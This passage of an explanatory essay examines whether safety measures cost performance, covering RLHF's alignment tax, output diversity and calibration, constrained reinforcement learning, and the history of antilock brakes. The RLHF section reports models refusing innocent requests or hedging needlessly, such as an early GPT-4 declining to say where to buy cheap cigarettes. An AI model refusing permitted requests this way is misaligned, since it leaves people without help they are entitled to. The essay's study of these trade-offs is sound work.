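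A mixture of the two sets worked much better, especially in large models. When the researchers increased the weight on harmlessness tenfold, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in the smallest reward model but only 1.5% in the largest. Helping and refusing do conflict, but a more capable model can better tell which requests to help with and which to refuse.

### Small models and large models

Bai and colleagues also asked whether alignment training compromises a model's abilities, and for large models they answered with an "almost-categorical no". They averaged scores on seven tests for models of different sizes. Small models scored much worse after RLHF, a loss they called a severe alignment tax. Models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters scored better after RLHF when the prompt contained no examples, and equally well when it did. Results on programming tests followed the same pattern,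 although the gains were modest, and a good prompt improved the largest base model slightly more than RLHF did.

They pointed out that studying only small models could lead to the wrong conclusion about large ones. They also noted that their comparison may have favored large models, because the human feedback came from conversations with 52-billion-parameter models.

Much later work on the alignment tax nevertheless used small models, because they take little compute to train. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2023) mainly used OpenLLaMA-3B, which has 3 billion parameters. As the reward rose during training, the model got steadily worse at translation and reading comprehension. Common-sense reasoning improved at first and then declined too.

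They compared many remedies, and the best was very simple. They took a weighted average of the model's parameters before RLHF (θ₀) and after it (θ):

averaged model = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ

This method beat nearly every other at keeping old abilities for a given level of reward. Allowing different weights for different layers worked better still. On Zephyr-7B-β, a public 7-billion-parameter model, that version raised the reading comprehension score from 37.47 to 38.93, the translation score from 36.55 to 37.23, and the win rate against GPT-4 from 8.10% to 9.32%. So at least some of the original loss was unnecessary. Lin and colleagues acknowledged that their method reduced the alignment tax but did not eliminate it.

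Size can't be the whole explanation, because the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT scored much lower until its developers mixed pretraining text into its later training. Without that text, its HellaSwag score dropped three to four points, while the large models of Bai and colleagues improved without any such mixing. Their choice of tests also helped, because most required the model to pick an answer, and InstructGPT had done worst when it had to write one.

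### Did fear of the cost delay RLHF?

RLHF took more than five years to go from its best-known early demonstration to being standard in chatbots:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2017 | Researchers use human comparisons to train Atari players and simulated robots |
| 2019–2020 | Researchers apply the method to language models that continue or summarise text |
| 2020 | OpenAI introduces GPT-3 and begins selling access to it |
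| January 2022 | OpenAI makes InstructGPT the default for its paying customers |
| November 2022 | OpenAI launches ChatGPT |
| March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4, also trained with RLHF |
| About 2024 | Lin and colleagues observe that nearly all the leading open models use some form of preference training |

Many of the open models used simpler variants of RLHF, such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

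The length of the delay depends on when the technique became workable. In 2017 it could train Atari players but not yet a general assistant. Counting from 2020, when there was both a capable base model and a successful trial on summaries, OpenAI's customers waited less than two years and the rest of the industry perhaps three. Bounds checks took decades to be adopted.

The people who feared that RLHF would reduce performance were also the first to adopt it. Ouyang and colleagues warned that "any technique with a high tax might not see adoption", and said that a tax would encourage the use of more capable but unaligned models. They responded by measuring the loss and reducing it. OpenAI then made InstructGPT the default although it still scored below GPT-3 on DROP and translation. None of these early papers describes a developer who held back a workable version of RLHF for fear of losing performance.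 This is weak evidence that no developer did so, since a company that decided against RLHF had no reason to publish a paper about it.

Weak base models explain more of the wait. Askell and colleagues wrote that researchers once had an excuse for not working on alignment directly, because highly capable general-purpose AI did not exist. The largest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, had 1.5 billion parameters. Bai and colleagues found that RLHF lowered the test scores of models around that size, so a researcher who tried it in 2019 might well have measured a substantial drop. Users might have liked the resulting model anyway, as they liked the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT. But OpenAI had no paying customers for a language model then, so nobody could collect customers' prompts to test this.

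The price of human labels mattered too. Askell and colleagues called human feedback "complex and potentially costly" and looked for ways to use less of it. Training the largest InstructGPT took about 65 petaflop/s-days of computing, less than 2% of the 3,640 used for GPT-3. Leike estimated that the whole project cost 5–20% as much as GPT-3, which suggests that most of the money went to human labor.

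Leike also thought that this cost hardly depends on the size of the model. If so, the same project for a base model that cost a tenth as much as GPT-3 would have added 50–200% to the cost of development. Paying for human feedback made little sense for a cheap model that few people used. It made more sense once companies had customers to satisfy and were spending so much on pretraining that the added expense was minor.

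RLHF is therefore a poor example of a safety technique delayed by fear of lost performance. The belief that bounds checks were slow discouraged work on them, but the belief that RLHF reduced performance led people to measure the losses and repair them. The difference is probably that a company that adopted RLHF got a product its customers liked better, so it had a commercial reason to find out whether the loss was avoidable.

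### "Uncensored" models

Some users came to believe that alignment training makes models duller and that they would be better off without it. In 2023 hobbyists began publishing "uncensored" versions of open models. Eric Hartford, a software engineer who made several well-known ones, deleted refusals and moralising answers from a set of training conversations and trained a base model on the rest. Hartford argued mainly that a novelist may need a character who does evil things, and that a model running on someone's own computer should do what its owner wants. But many users of these models also thought that the deleted material had made the originals less capable in general, which researchers can test.

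The closest test is in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI gave GPT-4 the multiple-choice parts of a range of exams. It averaged 73.7% before RLHF and 74.0% after. An average can hide losses in some subjects and gains in others, and multiple-choice questions don't measure how well a model writes. Still, if RLHF had made GPT-4 generally less intelligent, the exam scores should have dropped.

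The complaint has more support when it is about unhelpful answers. OpenAI acknowledged that RLHF can make a model refuse innocent requests or hedge too much. An early version of GPT-4 would not explain where to find cheap cigarettes. OpenAI then added a second source of reward. Another copy of GPT-4 checked each answer against written rules and penalised needless refusals. The later version advised against smoking and then listed places to buy cigarettes. Yoon and colleagues found that users may get a less practical answer even when the model does not refuse.

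The makers of the uncensored models removed the refusals but kept the example conversations that teach a model to follow instructions, because a base model without them is awkward to use. Users of these models rejected the training that limits what a model will do, not alignment training as a whole. The InstructGPT results do not measure the cost of those limits.

### Lost variety

Human preference was a better measure than the benchmarks, but it left out variety. Contractors judged InstructGPT by comparing one answer with another, which can't reveal that a model would give almost the same idea every time to a user who wants ten ideas for a story. Writing and brainstorming were the most common uses among OpenAI's customers, so many of them presumably valued variety.

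By 2022, Bai and colleagues knew that RLHF narrows the range of a model's answers. They saw this mainly as a problem for collecting varied training data, and dealt with it by showing their workers several versions of the model at once.

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) measured the narrowing at each stage of training. The researchers used Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters whose developers publish a copy from each stage. Each copy answered the same prompts 16 times, on 15 kinds of task, and the researchers measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The fully trained models kept only 34–38% of the base model's variety. The wording of the answers often became more varied even as their meaning converged, so a reader glancing at two answers could easily miss the change.

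Olmo 3 lost most of its variety by learning to imitate other AI models' answers, not through human preferences. In the version trained to reason step by step, imitating two other models removed 62% of the original variety, preference training removed another 4%, and the final reinforcement learning restored about 4%. In the chat version, imitation removed 38%, preference training 23% and reinforcement learning 5%. The chat version started from the reasoning version's imitation stage, so its training had to undo some of the earlier loss. Models that skipped imitation and preference training and went straight to reinforcement learning kept 93%. These figures suggest that the source and range of the example answers matter at least as much as the use of preferences.

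On a set of creative writing prompts, the 16 stories from the base model amounted to about 6.9 different ones, compared with about 2.6 for the trained models. But an AI judge preferred the trained models' stories more than 97% of the time. The trained models are much better for someone who wants one good story, but may not be for someone who wants many different ones.

Some of the lost variety had no value because it consisted of different wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct answers, 83% of the loss remained on a test of following precise instructions, but only 38% remained on a set of programming problems. Most of the loss on the programming problems therefore came from the model making fewer mistakes.

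Other researchers doubt that training creates the sameness. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) reports that base models converge on the same preferred answers if the prompt leads them to behave like an assistant. On this account, instruction training reveals and strengthens a pattern that the model learned from its original training text. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, re-examined a prominent claim that language models all give much the same answers. The original work had used answers to unrelated prompts as its baseline, and any two answers to one question look alike by comparison because they share a subject. Some sameness remained after Schaeffer and colleagues allowed for this, and they left open whether the broader claim is true.

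They also found that changing the prompt reliably increases variety. Karouzos and colleagues had concluded that nothing done after training can solve the problem by itself, but the change they tested was to stop the model from reasoning before it answered. That is very different from asking for something unusual, so their result doesn't rule out that better prompts could work.

Several groups are trying to keep both quality and variety. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) describes a training method in which one model answers in several distinct modes and is rewarded for differences between the answers only if the answers are good. *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (2025) uses a base model and its aligned version together.

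There is some evidence that safety and variety need not conflict. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (Janiak, Moska and colleagues, 2026) applied four kinds of preference training to the same 7-billion-parameter model. PPO and DPO made the model safest, and ORPO made it least safe. Overall variety was similar for all four, although one of its three component measures differed between methods.

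### Overconfident answers

A model is well calibrated if it is right 80% of the time when it is 80% confident. Researchers usually measure this by sorting answers into groups by confidence and comparing each group's average confidence with the share that were correct. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the size of the groups:

ECE = Σ (nₘ / N) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

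Here nₘ is the number of answers in group m and N is the total. If a model gives 100 answers with 90% confidence and gets 70 right, its error is 20 percentage points.

OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 was well calibrated before RLHF and much less so afterwards. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, found the same in six newer open models, using multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. On average, instruction training raised accuracy by 3.7 points but increased calibration error by 13.1 points. The increase varied widely between models. When the researchers also used the normal chat format, the error rose from 5.7 points to 10.9 in the largest Llama model and from 6.2 to 42.1 in the smallest Gemma model.

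Judged by accuracy alone, all six models improved. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) attributes the problem to how developers test their models. Most benchmarks give zero marks for both "I don't know" and a wrong answer, but a blind guess on a question with four options scores a quarter of a mark on average. Developers who train for the highest score therefore reward confident guessing.

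A model can use cautious language and still be poorly calibrated, for example by being too sure of its answers in an exam. When Ouyang and colleagues asked InstructGPT what would happen if someone fired a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could accurately predict the result. They suspected that the model hedged because they had told the contractors to reward humility.

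Overconfidence also has sources other than training on human feedback. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) tested models on mathematics before and after a different kind of reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that a computer can check. Their calibration errors were already above 30 points before this training, which made them more overconfident. Calibration also depends on how a question is worded. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) found that rephrasing a question changed the answers of Llama 2's chat version, which was trained by RLHF, more than those of its base version.

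Much of the damage seems repairable. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that models are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as the user's. Presenting the model's answer as the user's before asking how likely it was to be correct reduced calibration error by up to 26 points in one set of tests, averaged over the six models, with no retraining. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) reports that retraining the finished model for calibration improved calibration without reducing performance on language and knowledge tests. However, developers have little reason to take either step until customers or benchmarks penalise models for being confidently wrong.

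## Must a safety constraint lower performance? Constrained reinforcement learning

Researchers had to test language models to find out whether training on human feedback made them worse. When a safety technique is a limit on harm, part of the answer follows from logic. A limit removes options, and the best of the remaining options can't be better than the best of the original set. This seems to prove that a safety limit can never raise performance and may lower it.

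The proof is valid, but it applies only to the score that engineers wrote down, and only to a system that reaches the highest possible score. Constrained reinforcement learning is useful for seeing how much those two conditions matter, because its researchers set an exact limit on harm and measure it separately from reward.

### Reward, harm and a limit

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to earn as much reward as possible. A policy, written π, is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each situation. Its value is the total reward it earns on average:

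J(π) = E[Σ γᵗ rₜ]

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, E is an average over many runs, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Researchers call this setup a Markov decision process if what happens next depends only on the current situation and action.

A constrained Markov decision process adds a second signal, cₜ, for harm. It might be 1 whenever a robot hits something fragile and 0 otherwise. (Researchers call this signal the "cost", which has nothing to do with performance cost.) The average total harm is

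H(π) = E[Σ γᵗ cₜ]

and the agent's task is to

maximise J(π) subject to H(π) ≤ d

where d is a limit that a person chooses. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, take this definition from a 1999 book by Eitan Altman. The limit applies to the average, so an agent can satisfy it and still do a lot of harm on a few runs. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, mention stricter versions, such as a limit on the probability of exceeding some total, or a separate limit for each situation.

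Suppose a delivery robot has two policies. The fast one earns a reward of 10 and does 4 units of harm per run, and the slow one earns 6 and does no harm. If the robot uses the fast policy on a fraction p of its runs, it earns 6 + 4p and does 4p units of harm per run on average. If average harm is limited to 1 unit per run, p can be at most one quarter, so the highest average reward is 7 instead of 10.

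### How an agent learns to respect the limit

The most common approach, the Lagrangian method, turns the limit into a price on harm and adjusts the price during training. The agent maximises

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ(H(π) − d)

where λ, the multiplier, is the price of one unit of harm. Training repeats three steps:

1. The agent improves its policy for the current price.
2. The algorithm measures how much harm the policy does on average.
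3. The algorithm raises the price if harm is above the limit and lowers it, though never below zero, if harm is under the limit.

For the delivery robot, the right multiplier, or penalty per unit of harm, is 1. The fast policy then scores 10 − 4 = 6, the same as the slow one, so any mix of the two also scores 6. The multiplier also shows how much the best reward rises for each extra unit of harm allowed. Raising the limit from 1 to 2 would raise the best reward from 7 to 8.

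Finding the right mix of fast and slow driving is harder than finding the right penalty per unit of harm. At any penalty below 1 the robot always drives fast, and at any penalty above 1 it always drives slowly. Suppose the penalty starts at 0 and each update changes it by a tenth of the gap between harm and the limit. Fast driving exceeds the limit by 3, so the penalty rises by 0.3 per update and reaches 1.2 after four updates. The robot then switches to slow driving, which is 1 under the limit, so the penalty falls by 0.1 per update until it reaches 0.9 and the robot speeds up again. The robot settles into one fast update for every three slow ones. The averages are exactly right, but one policy in four breaks the limit badly and the others are more cautious than necessary.

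Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, describe a similar problem in real training. The usual update responds to accumulated violations. It overshoots and oscillates, which makes agents break their limits as they train. They damped these swings by making the update also respond to the current violation and its trend, as an industrial controller does.

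Many engineers skip the multiplier and choose a fixed penalty for harm. (The weight β that keeps a language model close to its starting point in RLHF is also a fixed penalty.) A fixed penalty can't produce the delivery robot's mix of fast and slow driving, because every value except exactly 1 makes the robot always drive fast or always drive slowly. Achiam and colleagues found a similar problem with a simulated four-legged robot that earned reward by running in a circle but had to stay inside a narrower safe area. With a penalty of 1 it caused enormous harm, and with a penalty of 5 it never learned to earn reward. An engineer who tried only a penalty of 5 could easily have concluded that safety ruins performance.

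### Why real performance can rise

Every policy that satisfies the limit was also available without it. The highest reward within the limit therefore can't exceed the highest reward overall, whatever the task and however good the algorithm. But the stated reward often leaves out the harm, and the people who use the system have to live with both. If each unit of harm really costs 2, the ranking of the delivery robot's policies changes:

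| Policy | Stated reward | Harm | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always fast | 10 | 4 | 2 |
| Always slow | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Fast on one run in four | 7 | 1 | 5 |

The limit lowers the stated reward by 3 and raises the true value by 3. A limit of 0 would be better still. These gains depend on how much each unit of harm lowers the true value. If each unit lowered it by only 0.5, the fast policy would be worth 8 and the mix 6.5, so the limit would make things worse. The two are equal when a unit of harm lowers the true value by 1, which is the multiplier. The dispute over whether a limit is worth having is therefore about whether that amount is above or below the multiplier, and no amount of training data on reward alone can settle it.

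A limit may also have no effect on the best policy. If the delivery robot's limit were 5, the robot could drive fast all the time without reaching it. The correct multiplier would then be zero, because permitting more harm would not increase the reward. *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025) describes a planner for self-driving cars that uses a separate multiplier for each situation, and the ideal value is zero wherever the car is safe anyway.

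The logical argument also depends on the agent finding the best policy, which agents with limited training rarely do. A limit that rules out disastrous actions leaves more of the training for useful ones. An agent without limits could in principle perform better, but it may fall further short of its best possible performance. The limit matters most outside simulators, where a robot that falls downstairs may need a week of repairs before it can learn anything else.

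### Constrained Policy Optimization

Achiam and colleagues introduced Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), the first general algorithm for training neural networks in this setting that was guaranteed to nearly satisfy the limit at every update. CPO allows only a small change to the policy at each update and first computes a new multiplier from scratch. The ordinary Lagrangian method carries its multiplier over from one update to the next, so the multiplier can be out of date.

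"Constrained Policy Optimization" tested its algorithm, CPO, in simulation on two tasks. In one, agents earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay within a smaller area. In the other, they earned reward for collecting green apples and had to avoid red bombs. The agents were a simple moving point, a four-legged robot and a humanoid. An algorithm trained without the limit on harm exceeded it on every task, which confirmed that the best unrestricted behaviour was unsafe. CPO kept harm close to the limit throughout, while a Lagrangian method often overshot or overcorrected. CPO generally earned at least as much reward as the Lagrangian method.

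The starting value of the multiplier had a large effect on the apparent loss in performance. When Achiam and colleagues started the Lagrangian method with a multiplier of 1,000 in the simplest tasks, the agent obeyed the limit but earned substantially less reward. The limit had not changed, so the extra loss came entirely from how they trained the agent.

### Safety Gym

OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) gave researchers a common set of simulated tasks for measuring reward and harm. Ray and colleagues used 18 of them. A point robot, a small car or a four-legged robot had to reach goals, press buttons or push a box while avoiding dangerous areas, fragile vases and moving objects. Each run lasted 1,000 steps, and the limit was an average of 25 unsafe steps per run.

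They compared two standard algorithms, PPO and TRPO, with Lagrangian versions of both and with CPO. The table shows both reward and harm above the limit relative to PPO.

| Algorithm | Reward | Harm above the limit |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| PPO with Lagrangian limit | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 |
| TRPO with Lagrangian limit | 0.33 | 0.02 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The Lagrangian versions lost 70–76% of the reward. CPO lost much less, but mainly because it exceeded the limit. CPO's failure contradicted the 2017 result, although Achiam worked on both studies. Ray and colleagues suspected that the new tasks were harder and magnified CPO's approximation errors. They had also left out a part of the original method that predicted unsafe states.

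A 70% loss would deter most engineers, but the results for different robots suggest that much of it came from the algorithms. With the Lagrangian limit, TRPO kept 39% of its reward on the point robot but only 8% on the four-legged one. Both robots faced the same kinds of hazards, and the four-legged robot learned to walk well without a limit, but the constrained algorithms couldn't teach it to walk safely. A robot that barely moves does little harm but earns almost no reward, so its score doesn't show how much a safe, competent robot would earn.

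Later work supports this. *Reinforcement Learning in a Safety-Embedded MDP with Trajectory Optimization* (2023) reduced the limit from 25 to 0, and Lagrangian methods then failed to earn a reasonable reward because their training became unstable. A method that explicitly planned the robot's path earned far more reward on the same tasks and caused very little harm. As with the early bounds checkers for C, much of the measured performance loss was avoidable with a better method.

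Safety Gym can't show how often safety limits reduce reward in practice, because its designers wanted tasks in which limits would reduce it. They put hazards in the robots' way and included the unrestricted algorithms partly to show that doing the task well did not automatically mean doing it safely. A warehouse robot whose fastest route is already clear of people would not lose reward by having to avoid them.

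### Shielding

A shield controls individual actions, whereas the Lagrangian method controls average harm. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) describes two ways to build a shield. It can be placed before the agent, where it provides a list of safe actions to choose from, or after the agent, where it checks the chosen action and replaces it only if it is unsafe. A shield for a water tank might stop the agent from opening the inlet when the tank is nearly full.

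The engineers must first write down a safety rule and a simplified model of the surroundings, which a program uses to work out which actions could lead to a violation. The agent is then guaranteed never to break the rule, even on its first day of training, but only if the model is right. A shield that forbids all harm also rules out the delivery robot's occasional fast run, so the robot earns 6 instead of 7.

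Shields are the clearest case of a restriction that can help an agent learn. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares training with and without shields in small grid worlds, averaging over five runs. In one world the agent had to cross slippery ground next to lava, and in another escape a pursuer. The shield was designed for a pursuer that always makes its best move, so the agent could spend its training on the task instead of learning by trial and error how to avoid capture. The software also generated the model of the environment automatically, which removes one of the main burdens of shielding, though a grid world is far easier to model than a factory.

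### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent experiments still show a conflict between safety and reward on many tasks, but its size varies widely. *SB-TRPO* (2025) has a setting that controls how strongly each update favours safety. When a simulated car had to reach goals, raising the setting from 0.75 to 0.80 increased the share of safe runs from 40% to 62% and cut the reward earned safely from 5.9 to 2.3. When the car had to drive in circles, the same change increased the share of safe runs from 96% to 99% and cut the reward earned safely from 10.2 to 8, a drop within the variation between runs.

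*Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) offers a simple measure for comparing such results, the percentage fall in harm for each 1% of reward lost. The delivery robot's limit cuts harm by 75% and reward by 30%, a ratio of 2.5. The ratio helps in choosing between algorithms, but it can't show whether the reduction in harm is worth the lost reward, because it leaves out how serious the harm is.

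Better training sometimes improves both reward and safety. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a model on records of other agents learning, so that it can pick up new tasks without further training. On DarkRoom, a simple navigation task, models trained on records with changing harm limits earned 0.12 to 0.17 more reward than models trained with a fixed limit, and they broke their limits less often. Adding a multiplier reduced both harm and reward, the latter by 0.044. The logical argument still holds, but the choice of training data affected reward several times as much as the multiplier did.

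*Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026) changes the Lagrangian method so that its multiplier no longer jumps between extremes. The paper tests the change on HASARD, a set of tasks in a three-dimensional video game. The agents stayed within their harm limits in all six settings, and in several they earned more reward and did less harm than human players. This shows that an agent can perform very well under a harm limit. It doesn't measure how much the limit lowered performance, which would require a comparison with the same agent without a limit.

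Setting a safety limit too tight by mistake can reduce reward. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026), agents had to learn the safety rule from people's preferences. One earlier method overestimated how harmful its actions were, so it stayed well within the true limit and earned less than it could have. *CRAX* (2026), a newer benchmark with an adjustable limit, found that agents could earn more by refining their strategies without leaving the safe range.

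When a rule has to be met, stating it as a limit can also give better performance than using a fixed penalty. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, trained an ordinary classifier, not a reinforcement learning agent, under a rule that its average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%. They tried 20 penalty values, and none came within one percentage point of the target. The closest that satisfied the rule gave 74% accuracy. The Lagrangian method, which treats the rule as a limit, hit the target for 15 of 20 step sizes and gave 84% accuracy. In two timing tests, it made training 1.6% and 5.2% slower.

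### Use in buildings and industry

The best-known industrial example is the cooling of Google's data centres. In 2016 an AI system began recommending settings to the operators. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reported that a new version was controlling the cooling directly at several sites. Every five minutes it predicted the effects of possible actions and chose the one that would use the least energy within its safety limits. It discarded actions whose effects it predicted with low confidence, and the local control system checked its choices again. Operators could take over at any time.

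The savings grew from 12% at launch to about 30% within nine months. Gamble and Gao wrote that they had deliberately kept the system within a narrow operating range and that this involved a "risk/reward trade off". They expected the narrow range to reduce savings but deployed the system anyway, planning to widen the range later.

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes more fully a related system in two other buildings. The system had to stay within 59 limits on its actions and 24 on measurements such as temperatures. At each step it evaluated up to 100,000 permitted actions, predicted the result of each, added a margin for uncertainty, and discarded any that might break a limit. It then usually picked the one with the lowest predicted energy use. Over three months the researchers alternated daily between this system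 and the existing rule-based controller. The new system used 9% less energy on a university campus and 13% less in a building with shops and flats, and it kept to its limits about as often as the old one.

Some of the limits reduced performance unnecessarily. Building managers had never had to write their rules down so precisely, and sometimes the rules conflicted so badly that no permitted action remained. The researchers also found that the old controller was taking useful actions that the new one was not allowed to take, so they worked with Trane, which provided the old controllers, to relax those limits. The 9% and 13% savings are relative to the old controller, so we can't tell from them how much energy the new one would have saved with no limits.

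Researchers disagree about whether the data-centre system counts as reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) includes the two buildings but not the data centres, because it found no public proof that Google's controller was more than a predictive one. Luo and colleagues, many of them at DeepMind and Google, describe the algorithms used in the buildings and the data centres as similar. Even in the two buildings, according to the survey, the agent recommended settings to the existing controllers rather than replacing them, and it handed control back when it could find no safe action.

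Unlike the two Google systems, the control system for heating and ventilation in a large commercial building in northern Europe used the Lagrangian method, according to *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024). Its agents were trained in a digital copy of the building and took over control in 2020.

Researchers usually justify this work by pointing to robots, but they mostly test it on simulated ones. Achiam and colleagues began with the danger of a factory arm injuring someone nearby, then tested their method on simulated runners. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) still leaves real robots to future work. Robot makers may use constrained methods without publishing them, so the literature is a poor guide to how common these methods are in factories.

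### What else holds it back

Tuning is a common complaint. Ramirez and colleagues concede that Lagrangian training can oscillate or diverge, and that the remedies add settings that must be tuned for every new problem, which "discourages adoption". In *Epigraph Form Reinforcement Learning-based Safe Trajectory Tracking Control* (2026), fast-growing multipliers destabilised the training of self-driving vehicles, which then behaved erratically in tests that combined real hardware with simulated traffic. The researchers trained each model only once, so chance may have contributed to these results.

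Another obstacle is the lack of an accurate simulator. Luo and colleagues had none and could collect only about 300 examples a day from each building. Even with a simulator, gains in simulation may not carry over to the real system. Lademann, Vincent and colleagues (2026), in *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems*, examined a learned controller for the heating network of a research factory in Darmstadt. In simulation, it cut operating costs from 8.8 to 7.2 cents per kilowatt-hour. In a three-day test on the real network, its operating costs were 8.6 cents per kilowatt-hour, compared with 8.3 for the ordinary controller. It also let the water fall further below the required temperature, by 3.5 degrees compared with 1.1.

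Lademann and colleagues attribute the controller's disappointing result to the gap between simulation and reality. Its designers had calibrated their simulator with measurements from the real network, but the learned controller still did much worse on the real network, where its temperature shortfall grew from 0.9 to 3.5 degrees. The designers had also allowed it only a few fixed settings to make it more stable, which limited how much it could save. That restriction can't explain the result, because the controller did well in the simulator under the same restriction. Lademann and colleagues add that operators may distrust a controller that behaves very differently from the one they know, even if it works.

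Guarantees are also weaker than they sound. CPO's promise is that harm after an update will be at most

d + √(2δ) γε / (1 − γ)²

where δ is the size of the permitted policy change and ε is the most that one step of the new policy could change expected future harm. If δ is 0.01 and γ is 0.99, the permitted excess over the limit is 1,400 times ε. Even a small ε can make that useless to someone running a chemical plant. *DEPLOY-RL* (2026) takes a more practical approach and tests finished policies before anyone uses them. On papermaking and chemical-process tasks it reached a decision in 88.6% of cases with a false approval rate of 4.4%. When it is unsure, the plant goes back to a conventional controller.

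None of these works describes a company that rejected constrained reinforcement learning because it expected the limit to reduce reward. Ramirez and colleagues discuss five arguments for keeping fixed penalties, and none concerns lost performance: some goals are only preferences, penalties are convenient, they often work well enough, constrained problems can be hard to solve, and a policy that meets a limit in training may violate it later. This is weak evidence that expected performance loss did not deter companies, since they rarely publish their reasons for not using a method, but Google's case also supports that conclusion.

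The belief that safety lowers performance also had less opportunity to delay adoption here than it did with bounds checks. Unchecked C++ was already widely used, so programmers who thought checks were slow could carry on without them. Heating plant owners seldom have an unrestricted learning agent they could keep using. They have a conventional controller that works, and they would probably not let a learning agent control the boilers without limits. The limits therefore make the agent's extra savings possible, even if an agent without limits would save more in theory.

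## Were the benefits judged better than the costs? Antilock brakes, traction control and stability control in cars

The disputes over bounds checks, truck brakes and limits on learning agents were mostly about how much performance a safety technique takes away. Anyone deciding whether to adopt one also has to estimate how much harm it prevents, and that estimate can be just as wrong. Antilock brakes for cars did very well on test tracks, and brake experts expected them to make crashes rarer and less severe. After millions of American cars had them, researchers found almost no change in fatal crashes. Electronic stability control (ESC), which uses much of the same hardware, later prevented a much larger share of fatal crashes.

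### An option that few buyers wanted

The first antilock brakes in cars came from aircraft. In the 1950s British government researchers fitted the Maxaret, a mechanical device that Dunlop made for aeroplanes, to a Morris saloon. The first trial was disappointing, according to *Review of Ann Johnson's Hitting the Brakes* (2011). Jensen, a small British carmaker, put the Maxaret in a sports car in 1966 but built only 320 of the cars.

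American carmakers tried electronic systems next. In late 1969 Ford began offering Sure-Track, which controlled only the rear wheels, for about $195, according to *Anti-lock Brakes*, a history by the classic-car insurer Hagerty. *Evolution of Sure-Track Brake System* (Madison and Riordan, 1969) gave reliability and commercial acceptance among the reasons for this simpler design. Hagerty's history lists Chrysler's Sure-Brake, which controlled all four wheels, at $351.50 on the 1971 Imperial, a luxury car that started at just over $6,000. *Popular Science* tested Sure-Brake and reported that it shortened stops on slippery surfaces by 40%.

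Hagerty estimates that fewer than 5% of Imperials had the Sure-Brake antilock system, and Chrysler dropped it after 1973. Price alone can't explain the low sales, because the option cost less than the car's stereo with a tape player. Buyers who could afford either seem to have thought the brakes less useful than the stereo, and Chrysler and its dealers probably did little to persuade them. The system also made a clunking noise four times a second in a panic stop, and Chrysler's manual advised owners to practise using the system so that the noise wouldn't alarm them.

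In Germany, poor reliability delayed antilock brakes. Mercedes-Benz presented an antilock system in 1970, but its analogue electronics were not reliable enough for mass production, according to AutoConnectedCar's *MB History of Safety Since 1978* (2019). Bosch later built a digital version that combined more functions in fewer parts, and *Antiskid System Passenger Cars a Digital Electronic Control Unit* (1979) gives reliability as the reason for the change. Buyers of the Mercedes S-Class could order it from December 1978, according to The Auto Channel's *ABS* (2009).

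The historian Ann Johnson also treats reliability as central. *Unpacking reliability* (Johnson, 2001) compares Bosch's system with the failed ones from Dunlop, Kelsey-Hayes (which made Ford's) and Bendix (which made Chrysler's). It attributes Bosch's success to how engineers and their customers settled what counted as reliable enough. *Hitting the Brakes* (Johnson, 2009) follows the work from the first patents in the 1930s and rejects carmakers' simple story of steady progress. *Review of Hitting the Brakes* (Klausner, 2010) notes that carmakers had been reluctant to use electronics at all because they doubted that electronics were reliable. Klausner appears to have worked for Bosch, so the review's praise for Bosch's competence needs some caution. But the doubts were sound, as shown by the analogue antilock systems that American regulators in effect forced onto trucks in 1975, while Mercedes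 was keeping its own off the market.

*The Long-Term Effect of ABS in Passenger Cars and LTVs* (Kahane and Dang, 2009), a study for NHTSA, describes how the brakes then spread in the United States. (LTVs are light trucks and vans, including SUVs.) Some BMW, Lincoln and Mercedes models had four-wheel antilock brakes as standard in 1985, and most General Motors cars had them by 1992. From 1994 on, at least 55% of new cars had them each year. No law required this, but buyers had come to like the brakes, partly because they believed the brakes would stop the car quickly.

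### Stopping distance

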